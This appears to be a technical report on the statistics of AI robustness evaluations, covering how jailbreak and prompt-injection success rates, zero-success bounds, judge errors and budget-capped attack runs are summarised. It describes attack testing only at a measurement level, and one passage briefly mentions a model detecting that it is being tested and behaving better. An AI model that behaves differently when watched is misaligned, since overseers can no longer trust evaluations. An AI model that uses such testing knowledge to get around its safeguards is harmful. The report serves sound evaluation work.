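# Summarising attack success rates when many results are zero or cut off by a budget

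## What a robustness evaluation records and what goes missing

A robustness evaluation measures how well an AI model's refusals hold when someone tries to get around them. Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, but people have found many ways to disguise a request or press it until the model complies. Evaluators take a set of requests that the model should refuse, try several of these methods on each, and count the successes. A closely related test, for prompt injection, hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, and counts how often the agent follows it. Developers publish these counts when they release a model, and government institutes and independent testers publish them too.

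The counts usually go into a table with a row for each type of attack and a column for each model. For a well-defended model, many entries are zero. A zero may mean that the attack cannot work, or that it works one time in 500 and the evaluators tried it 100 times. Other entries are incomplete because the run ran out of money or time. Medicine and engineering have dealt with such data for decades (patients who outlive the study, readings too faint for the instrument), and most of the statistical methods needed here come from those fields.

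### From a request to a success rate

A request is one harmful task from the test set. An attack type is one method of disguising or pressing a request, and each type has its own row in the table. An attempt is one try at one request with one attack type. The attacker sends a prompt, the model responds, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, scores the response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

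Each step of an attempt involves chance: the attacker may word the prompt differently each time, the model samples its response, and an automated judge may rule differently on a second reading. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every attempt at a given request as a fresh draw of all three steps, with a fixed probability of ending in a 1. This probability, the per-attempt success rate, differs from request to request and can't be observed directly. The evaluator observes only k successes in n attempts.

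The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. With one attempt at each of K requests, it is the number of 1s divided by K, also written ASR@1. ASR@N allows N attempts per request, and a request counts as broken if any of them succeeds:

ASR@N = (1/K) × Σ max(s_i1, …, s_iN)

Here s_ij is the verdict on attempt j at request i, and the sum runs over the K requests. (Feng and colleagues define both quantities as expected values, so published figures are estimates.) Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports prompt injection results in this form. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the company's success rates within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

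If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that when p = 1%, at least one success in 392 attempts is 98% likely. They also find the name "attack success rate" misleading, because it measures how many of the attacker's goals are achieved, not how many attacks succeed.

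The two counts can differ widely. Anthropic reports both in the July 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). If a scenario counts as a request, 32.5% is the ASR@200 and 0.56% is an estimate of the ASR@1.

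A single ASR for a whole evaluation also hides the separate results it combines. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 proprietary models and recommended that developers publish a separate ASR for each attack strategy, because the models differed widely within each strategy.

Then there is the judge, who can create successes or lose them. Suppose that an attack truly succeeds at a rate α, that the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes, and that it wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. The expected ASR with one attempt per request, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is then

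TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When α is zero, the measured success rate equals the judge's FPR. If the judge wrongly flags one failure in 100, an attack that never works will show a 1% success rate. Under ASR@100, about 63% of requests will show at least one false success if the judge's errors are independent. A judge that misses real successes lowers the measured rate and adds zeros to the table.

### Censoring and truncation

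Statisticians call an observation censored when they observe the case but know its value only within bounds. *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients* gives the standard definitions. A value is right-censored at c if it is known only to be at least c, left-censored at c if it is known only to be at most c, and interval-censored if it is known only to lie between two limits.

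Right-censoring is the easiest to find in robustness data. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) attack AI agents with up to ten plans per prompt and stop at the first plan that works. For each prompt, they record the number of that plan, from 1 to 10, or an infinity sign if all ten fail, although an eleventh might have worked. This is the time to first success, where "time" can mean attempts, plans, dollars or hours. The UK government used hours when it presented a report by its AI Security Institute, saying that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

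An evaluation that finds no harmful response may have completed its search or run out of budget. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a systematic search through all the responses a model could give above a chosen likelihood. If the search finishes without finding a harmful response, it guarantees that there are none above that likelihood. If it times out first, the result is inconclusive. Timeouts made up 41% of cases for one version of the Llama 3.1 model and 70% for another. Ordinary repeated attempts never reach a point where the search is complete, because an evaluator can always make another attempt.

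Results are interval-censored when evaluators report them only after certain numbers of attempts. On one prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic gives the probability that an attack has succeeded after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, it was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen. The difference of 1.8 percentage points represents cases where the first success came anywhere from the second to the fifteenth attempt. The ten-attempt figure narrows that range but does not identify the exact attempt.

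Left-censoring is familiar from laboratories. A laboratory tests a range of concentrations to find how much of an antibody neutralises half of a virus sample. *Panels of HIV-1 Subtype C Env Reference Strains for Standardized Neutralization Assessments* explains that a result is written "<y" if the lowest concentration neutralises at least half the sample, and ">x" if the highest does not. One column can hold both kinds of entry, and the cutoff can vary within it. For one antibody tested against 200 viruses, most values were exact, but 38 were recorded as ">20" and four as ">50" micrograms per millilitre.

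Robustness tables tend to show "0%" where a laboratory would write "<y". For Claude Opus 5 in a browser test with the strongest safeguards on, Anthropic reports successful attacks in 0% of attempts and 0 of 129 scenarios. Readers can interpret that zero because the system card also gives the budget cap of 10 attempts per scenario. In the coding test, 27 of the 40 scenarios also had no successful attack, but the attacker made 200 attempts at each. No success after 10 attempts and no success after 200 are different findings, even if a table shows both as zero.

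Truncation is worse than censoring because the whole case is missing from the data. The review *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a fleet of power transformers that engineers began to monitor in 1980. A transformer still running today has a right-censored lifetime, but one that failed in 1975 has no entry, so the fleet looks more durable than it was.

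Evaluations also truncate data, often for good reasons. The benchmark with results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts consists of 1,130 attacks that Anthropic selected because they had transferred well from one model to another. Attacks that transferred badly were left out rather than recorded as zeros, so the success rate is presumably higher than it would be for everything that participants in the original competition submitted. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic computed the ASR as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered, which excluded planted instructions that the model never came across. The right method can still use the information in a censored row, but a truncated case leaves no row, so the reader needs to know the selection rule and even then may not know how many cases it removed.

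### One zero, two readings

Suppose that an evaluator makes 100 attempts with one attack type and none succeeds. Someone who wants to know how strong the attack is will read this as a per-attempt success rate below some floor. Someone who wants to know how long an attacker must keep going will read it as a time to first success above 100. The rate is left-censored, the time is right-censored, and the evidence is the same 100 verdicts. If the attempts are independent and share a success rate p, then with T for the time to first success,

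P(no success in 100 attempts) = P(T > 100) = (1 − p)^100

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An upper bound on the success rate therefore gives a lower bound on the average number of attempts needed. A zero in a table of success rates and a run cut short by a budget cap are the same observation, since both record that no success occurred in the attempts made.

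The two readings are not equally certain. We know that the first success in this run lay beyond attempt 100, but we only infer that the attack's success rate lies below a floor. That inference can be wrong, because an attack with a 1% success rate fails 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. A confidence bound sets the floor according to the risk of error one accepts.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI security research, has published one result both as a zero and as a lower bound on cost. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, looking for "universal jailbreaks", which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also puts the cost of finding one on those models "above $14,200 and rising", against roughly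 $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $58 is an estimate of the cost, while the $14,200 is the spending level at which the search had still found nothing. This lower bound rises whenever testers spend more without success, whether or not the model has changed. The ratio between the two figures, about 245, is therefore also only a lower bound.

The results an evaluator saves determine what can be analysed later. An evaluator who stops at the first success, as Talokar and colleagues do, knows when it came but not how often the same attack would have worked again. Making all 100 attempts and saving only the total gives a good estimate of the success rate but loses the timing. Saving every verdict in order preserves both and takes almost no extra effort. Evaluators do not yet do this routinely. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, ran new experiments for their case study because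 the logged data from earlier work did not suffice.

### Two models with the same average

From here on, this report uses an example with invented numbers. Evaluators try ten attack types on two models, making 100 independent attempts with each type on each model. For simplicity, every attempt with a given type on a given model has the same chance of success, regardless of the request.

| Attack type | Successes on model A (of 100) | Successes on model B (of 100) |
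|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| All types | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |

Both models have an average attack success rate of 10%, but for most purposes they are very different. An attacker who knows the best attack type succeeds on 60% of attempts against model A and 15% against model B. A developer who blocks types 1 and 2 removes every known success on model A but only 29 of the 100 on model B. If the evaluators had published only the types that succeeded at least once, which is truncation, the average for model A would have risen to 50% while model B's stayed at 10%.

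Real tables show the same pattern, with scenarios in place of attack types. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded (about 15 of 2,800), all in one of 14 scenarios.

The number of types that succeed at least once also depends on the budget. If the shares in the invented table are the true rates, the expected number with one attempt per type is one on either model. With 10 attempts per type it is two on model A and about six on model B, and with 100 it is two and nearly ten. An evaluation that stopped after one attempt per type could not have distinguished the models by this count.

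A summary of such a table therefore needs to report three things. The first is magnitude, or how often attacks succeed across all types, which is 10% for both models using the plain average. The second is breadth, or how many types succeed more often than a stated threshold, which is two for one model and ten for the other if any success counts. The third is the budget at which those figures hold. Antibody researchers plot magnitude and breadth together in a single curve, as in *Longitudinal effects of SARS-CoV-2 breakthrough infection on imprinting of neutralizing antibody responses*.

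## What zero successes establish

In the invented example, eight attack types each failed in all 100 attempts on model A. The evaluators can calculate how high each success rate could be before 100 straight failures became implausible, but they can't conclude that these attacks never work.

### The upper bound

For independent attempts with success rate p, the probability of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as p grows. Evaluators usually treat a result with a probability below 5% as implausible, so they look for the p at which the probability is exactly 5%:

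(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With zero successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of 100-attempt evaluations would contain at least one success. The detection floor of a 100-attempt evaluation is therefore 2.95%, which is a weak guarantee because an attacker with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

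The "rule of three" is a shortcut to nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 attempts. The shortcut is less accurate when n is small. For ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it only for samples above 30. For a single attempt the exact bound is 95%, so one refusal rules out only success rates above 95%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates this with harmful requests repeated word for word. According to an AI judge, half of them eventually drew a harmful answer, and an informal manual review put the share at 42%.

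Published bounds for the same data can differ because some are one-sided and others are two-sided. The 2.95% bound is one-sided and puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard two-sided exact interval, allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure for an attack type that succeeded on none of 100 requests. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because the formula works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, for example, the one-sided bound for 100 failures is 4.5%.

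The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound above the true success rate, not the probability that this particular attack's rate is below the bound. (A Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely does give such a probability, and its bound is almost the same, 2.92%.) If 20 attack types each truly succeed 2.95% of the time, about one will show zero successes after 100 attempts each.

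The upper bound is also not an estimate of the true rate. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make such effects look more common than they are. If none of 300 patients had a side effect, the rule gives an upper bound of 1%, even if the true rate is one in 100,000. Similarly, ranking attack types by their upper bounds could put the least tested type at the top.

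Two popular methods give no usable bound when every result is zero. The bootstrap resamples the observed results with replacement and measures how much the averages vary. If all 100 results are zeros, every new sample is too, so the interval is [0, 0]. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution also has zero width, because its width is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. An evaluator who used either method would report complete certainty, even after only three attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. It found that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited frequentist methods are much more reliable.

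### Counts and limits

Zero successes in 100 attempts is an ordinary binomial result. The true success rate, p, is uncertain, as it would be after 40 successes, but the count is complete, so an analysis can include its likelihood, (1 − p)^100, alongside those of the other results. The count becomes censored when a publisher replaces it with a limit.

Suppose evaluators make 500 attempts and the table prints only "below 1%". The number of successes could be anything from zero to four. A reader who knew it was zero could put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.6%, but a reader who sees only the printed limit has to allow for four successes, which raises the bound to about 1.8%. If the table also omits the number of attempts, the reader can't compute a bound.

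Keeping the counts therefore removes much of the problem, but developers have often left them out. Kaur (2026) reviewed nine disclosures about models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec. In this preliminary review, only one result came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

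### When attempts repeat one another

The formula assumes independent attempts. Suppose evaluators try 100 requests ten times each and never succeed. If the 1,000 attempts are independent, the upper bound is 0.30%. But the ten attempts at one request share its subject and much of its wording, and a model that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again.

Survey statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts at the same request are no more alike than attempts at different requests, and 1 if all ten always have the same outcome. With m attempts per request, the design effect is

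DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 attempts are worth about 182 independent ones. Putting 182 into the exact formula raises the bound from 0.30% to 1.6%.

Kaur warns that this last step is only a first approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no successes. A beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies across requests according to a beta distribution, is more principled. With ρ = 0.5 and an average rate μ, the probability of ten failures at one request is the product of (1 − μ/j) for j from 1 to 10. Raising that product to the 100th power and setting it equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on μ of about 1.0%. The design-effect bound was therefore too high in this case, but the bound that assumed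 independence was too low by a larger margin.

Counting requests rather than attempts avoids the need to know ρ. No attempt succeeded on any of the 100 requests, so if the requests are independent, the upper limit on the ASR@10 is 2.95%, however correlated the attempts at each request are. The same limit applies to the average per-attempt rate, which can't exceed the ASR@10.

Zero successes can't narrow this range, because an evaluator estimates ρ by checking whether successes cluster in a few requests. A very low success rate would be likely to produce a thousand failures whatever the correlation. The evaluator has to take a value of ρ from attack types that did succeed, or show the bound for several values. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, which had no successes in 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, the bound on the per-attempt rate runs from 0.23% if all attempts were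 independent to 2.3% if only the scenarios were independent.

Zhang and colleagues found the extreme case in their own work. One of their attack types always produced the same prompt, and the model ran with randomness switched off, so 100 attempts at a request amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. Every stored response was genuine, so reading them didn't reveal the fault. The team switched randomness on and reran the whole experiment. They also proposed checking for the fault by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. After the rerun, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 across their main results. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

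Requests can also resemble one another, because benchmark builders often write many of them from one template. Kaur calculates that a correlation of only 0.1 within families of 25 requests reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. An expert human tester who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial, because the prompts are steps in a single campaign. A second trial requires starting again with another tester or another random seed.

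Even a published count can leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. This gives a sound estimate of the rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but readers can't derive the rate per response because the card omits the number of harmful responses.

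### The judge's floor

More attempts lower the detection floor, but they do nothing about errors by the judge. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen took an equation of the same form as the one for the expected ASR and solved it for the true rate. In their terms, the judge's TPR is its sensitivity, and its specificity is 1 − FPR, the share of failures that it correctly passes over:

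true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of attempts. The corrected success rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 60, of which about 31 are real successes and 29 are false alarms. It misses three or four other successes.

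*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI judges and provides a confidence interval. It also shows that the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below a threshold, which is 23% for the judge in this example. Uncorrected results will therefore usually overstate how often attacks on a well-defended model succeed.

The correction needs a calibration set, which is a sample of responses labelled by both people and the judge. The size of this set matters a great deal at low success rates. Suppose the evaluators in the same example, with 1,000 attempts, estimated the judge's accuracy from 100 real successes and 100 real failures. Lee and colleagues' interval would then run from 0 to 7.0%, so the data would be compatible with an attack that never works. With 1,000 labelled failures, the interval would narrow to between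 1.5% and 5.7%. Labelled failures matter more than labelled successes here because almost every attempt is a failure, and a small error in the specificity applies to all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible.

If the observed rate falls below the judge's false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a paper from outside security, uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments make similar points. The judge's specificity is 96.8%, so the paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is under 3.2%. Such a zero means that the observed rate was no higher than the judge's usual error rate. The 3.2% threshold is uncertain because it rests on three errors among 94 pairs, which is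 compatible with an error rate from about 0.7% to 9%.

When the judge flags nothing, the concern is its sensitivity, meaning the share of real successes it recognises. With no flags in 100 attempts, the upper bound on the rate of flagged attempts is 2.95%, but if the judge recognises only half of real successes, the true rate could be as high as 5.9%. If it recognises none, the zero puts no bound on the true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, a company preprint, describe an automated check on a food-ordering agent that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge had often detected such problems, but nobody had connected its quality scores to the pass-or-fail decision. No formula can recover the true rate from that zero. The medical guide to adverse effects recommends checking how thoroughly the investigators looked,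 as well as how many patients they studied, whenever a study reports zero.

False positives also build up over repeated attempts, as the earlier example of a 1% error rate showed. Even at 0.5% per attempt, a model that resists every attack would show an ASR@100 of 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, if the errors were independent. Keeping that figure below 1% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that a judge is this accurate requires it to classify about 30,000 known failures without a mistake.

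Measured false-positive rates are much higher. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels, and the best of them wrongly flagged 5.8% of failures as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. At 5.8%, ten attempts per request would give a perfectly safe model an apparent success rate of 45%. The rate would probably be lower in most real runs. The dataset with the 3.9% rate leaves out refusals, and a judge should rarely mistake a flat refusal for a success. Errors may also recur on the same request instead of falling at random, in which case fewer requests would be wrongly flagged.

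A large human check found that false positives can far outnumber real successes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on 1,437, or 22%. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts.) In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after correction. The researchers corrected the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This can't substitute for the Rogan–Gladen correction, because precision falls as real successes become rarer, even if the judge stays the same. The study also can't be used to estimate the judge's specificity, because people labelled only flagged responses. The same selection weakens its headline finding that other judges did little better than chance,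 because they were tested only on responses that one judge had already flagged.

Its practical advice to collect several flagged responses per request before declaring the request broken is still sound. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being genuine, at least one of five would be genuine about 70% of the time. Evaluators of well-defended models can more simply read every flagged response, since a 0.5% false-positive rate produces only about 50 false flags in 10,000 attempts. This removes the false successes, but evaluators still need to check a sample of the unflagged responses to find out what the judge missed.

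All these corrections assume that the judge's error rates in the calibration set carry over to the test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate still holds when the mix of successes and failures changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly a success. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that this condition often fails under attack, since judges' accuracy varied with the attack type, the model and the request. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how far it can fail in an ordinary knowledge test. For one judge grading biology answers, the denominator of the correction was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. Fiedler also found a case where using one calibration set for two models reversed their ranking, and recommends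 reporting the denominator for each model.

Other recent methods use the human labels differently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with more efficient estimators. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes one of these, which predicts the human verdict from the judge's verdict across the large unlabelled set, then adds the average error of those predictions in the labelled set. This avoids dividing by a small number, but each model needs its own labels. Lee and colleagues also show that such estimators can become biased when the labelled responses differ from the test responses.

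### From "no success was found" to "the model is safe"

People often move from a clean result to a claim of safety without spelling out the steps. If "unsafe" means that attacks succeed at some intolerable rate or more, the argument needs these premises:

1. The judge found no success in n attempts.
2. The judge would have recognised a success.
3. If the model were unsafe, n attempts would very probably have produced a success.
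4. The attempts resemble those that real attackers will make.

The judge's sensitivity decides whether the second premise holds. The third is a matter of arithmetic, and Kaur works it out by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated harm rate, and under the other it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by the probability under the second:

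Λ = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it provides strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget.

With one attempt at each of 520 requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, zero successes are good evidence about common failures but nearly worthless as evidence about rare ones. If the elevated rate is 1%, the result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so someone who began with even odds should put the chance of elevated risk at about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to about 43%.

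The number of requests needed depends on the standard of proof. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 requests keep an unsafe model's chance of a clean result below 5%, as given by solving the upper-bound formula for n. A clean result must cover 458 requests to shift the odds tenfold towards safety. This second standard is stricter because it also accounts for how often a model with the acceptable harm rate of 0.5% would produce a clean result. With 458 requests, that happens only about one time in ten, so a developer who insisted on a clean result would reject about nine in ten models with that acceptable rate.

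Kaur also compares the strength of a clean result as evidence with that of a single success. For 520 requests, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of 0.00133, about one in 750. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and it is inversely proportional to the number of requests. Strength of evidence is given below in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

| Elevated rate | No success in 520 | One success in 520 |
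|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards safety | 2.77 bits towards safety |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards safety | 0.88 bits towards safety |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards safety | 0.63 bits towards elevated risk |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safety | 0.96 bits towards elevated risk |

The first two rows need careful reading because, at a 1% rate, a clean result and a single success both point towards safety. An unsafe model would produce about five successes in 520 attempts and an acceptable one two or three, so a single success is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. Kaur presents it as encouraging that the clean result outweighs the single success at this rate, but the two point in opposite directions only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. A verified success also establishes that the model can produce the harmful output, a question that failed attempts can't settle.

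A failed testing campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the campaign was more likely to succeed against an unsafe one. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, because failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable model. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of both, failure is equally likely in either case and the odds don't change. Success rates against acceptable models can be this high if the judge counts harmless answers as successes, or if "unsafe" refers to a dangerous ability that the model may lack even when it complies. A high success rate on other models therefore doesn't guarantee that zero successes are informative.

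To judge how much zero successes show, evaluators need to know how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against one known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report the result. The success rate against an acceptable model is harder to obtain. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the reference result will also overstate what the campaign would have caught.

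The premise about real attackers is the hardest to defend, because more attempts of the same kind don't support it. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on two protected models with one attack type and had no successes. A second attack type, with the same number of attempts and the same protection, succeeded on 22 of the requests on one model and 15 on the other. The 3.6% bound was correct for the first attack type but did not apply to the second. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for another set unless something links the two. Testing that link would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

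Even when all four premises hold, someone has to decide what rate is tolerable and how much evidence to require. Kaur bases the amount of evidence on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, should require a hundredfold shift in the odds. That takes 915 requests without a success at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at a rate of one in 10,000, which is about 44 times as many requests as in the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

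## Attacks stopped by a budget cap

The bounds in the last section apply when the number of attempts is fixed. Many evaluators instead attack each request until it breaks or the budget runs out, because further attempts at a broken request cost money without changing the ASR. The result for each request is a time to first success, which is right-censored if the budget runs out first. Medical researchers use survival analysis for such data.

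### Survival, discovery and hazard

Let T be the number of the attempt that first breaks a request. Three functions describe how T varies from request to request:

- The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that a request is still unbroken after t attempts.
- The discovery curve, D(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability that it has broken by attempt t.
- The hazard, h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t), is the probability that attempt t breaks a request that has held until then.

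A request that survives t attempts has survived each of them in turn, so

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, replaces each hazard in this product with the share observed in the data. If n_s requests are unbroken and still under attack when attempt s begins, and d_s of them break at that attempt, the factor for attempt s is 1 − d_s/n_s. A run that stops early counts towards n_s up to its last attempt and then drops out, so evaluators can use what they learned from it without guessing what would have happened next.

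If every run has the same cap and none stops early, the estimator gives the same result as counting successes directly. Requests leave only when they break, so n_(s+1) = n_s − d_s and each factor equals n_(s+1)/n_s. Multiplied together, the factors cancel to leave the share of requests still unbroken, so the discovery curve at attempt k is the observed ASR@k. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) plots a curve of this kind for four models, showing the share of 50 harmful behaviours its attack had achieved within each number of attempts.

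### Ten requests and a cap of 20

Suppose evaluators attack ten requests with a cap of 20 attempts each. The attack succeeds on five requests, at attempts 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9. One run ends after attempt 4 because the connection fails. The other four runs reach the cap without success.

| Attempt | Requests under attack | Requests broken | Hazard | Survival after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
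| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.467 |

At all other attempts the hazard is zero and survival does not change. The interrupted run is among the nine requests under attack at attempt 2 but not among the six at attempt 5. Survival ends at 0.467, so the estimated ASR@20 is 53.3%.

Leaving out the interrupted run gives an ASR of 5/9, or 55.6%, but discards the four failed attempts on that request. Counting the request as unbroken gives 50%, but assumes that another 16 attempts would also have failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate lies between these two simpler ones because it shares the interrupted request's weight equally among the six requests still under attack. Two of those six later broke, so the interrupted request adds a third of a success to the five observed ones.

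An estimate from only ten requests is imprecise. The usual standard error for a survival curve, from Greenwood's formula, is the survival estimate times the square root of the sum of d_s/[n_s(n_s − d_s)] over the attempts so far. Here it is 0.166. The 95% interval for survival at the cap runs from 0.15 to 0.74, calculated on the transformed scale that Talokar and colleagues use to keep the limits between 0 and 1.

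The median time to first success is attempt 9, the first attempt at which survival falls to one half or below. If the last request to break had held instead, survival would have ended at 0.583, and the evaluators could only have reported that the median was above 20.

### Averaging times when some are missing

The ordinary mean of T is out of reach, because half the times are unknown. The restricted mean avoids the problem by averaging the smaller of T and the cap. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the cap, or the sum of S(t) from t = 0 to 19:

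1 + 0.9 + (3 × 0.7) + (4 × 0.583) + (11 × 0.467) = 11.5 attempts

This figure means that an attacker who moves on after a success or 20 failures will make about 11.5 attempts per request on average. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports the same quantity as "average total attempts", with a cap of five attempts and each failed run counted as five.

Averaging only the five successes gives 3.8 attempts, about a third of the restricted mean. The successes-only average leaves out the requests that took longest, and it can make the weaker of two attacks look stronger. Suppose one attack breaks a single request out of ten, on the first attempt, while another breaks nine out of ten after an average of four attempts. Their successes-only averages are 1 and 4, but with a cap of 20 their restricted means are 18.1 and 5.6.

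Averages that count only successful attacks are nevertheless common. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a mean of about 2.7 conversational turns to success and a median of 2, both of which exclude failed attacks, including one that lasted 15 turns. *SIR* (2026) compares two methods of attacking computer-use agents, each given ten tries per task, by their average number of tries on the tasks they eventually broke. The newer method needed about half as many. The paper notes that the older method's successes were concentrated on its easiest tasks. This biases the comparison in the older method's favour, so the newer method probably does need fewer tries. If the newer method had broken only the easy tasks, the same table would have been misleading.

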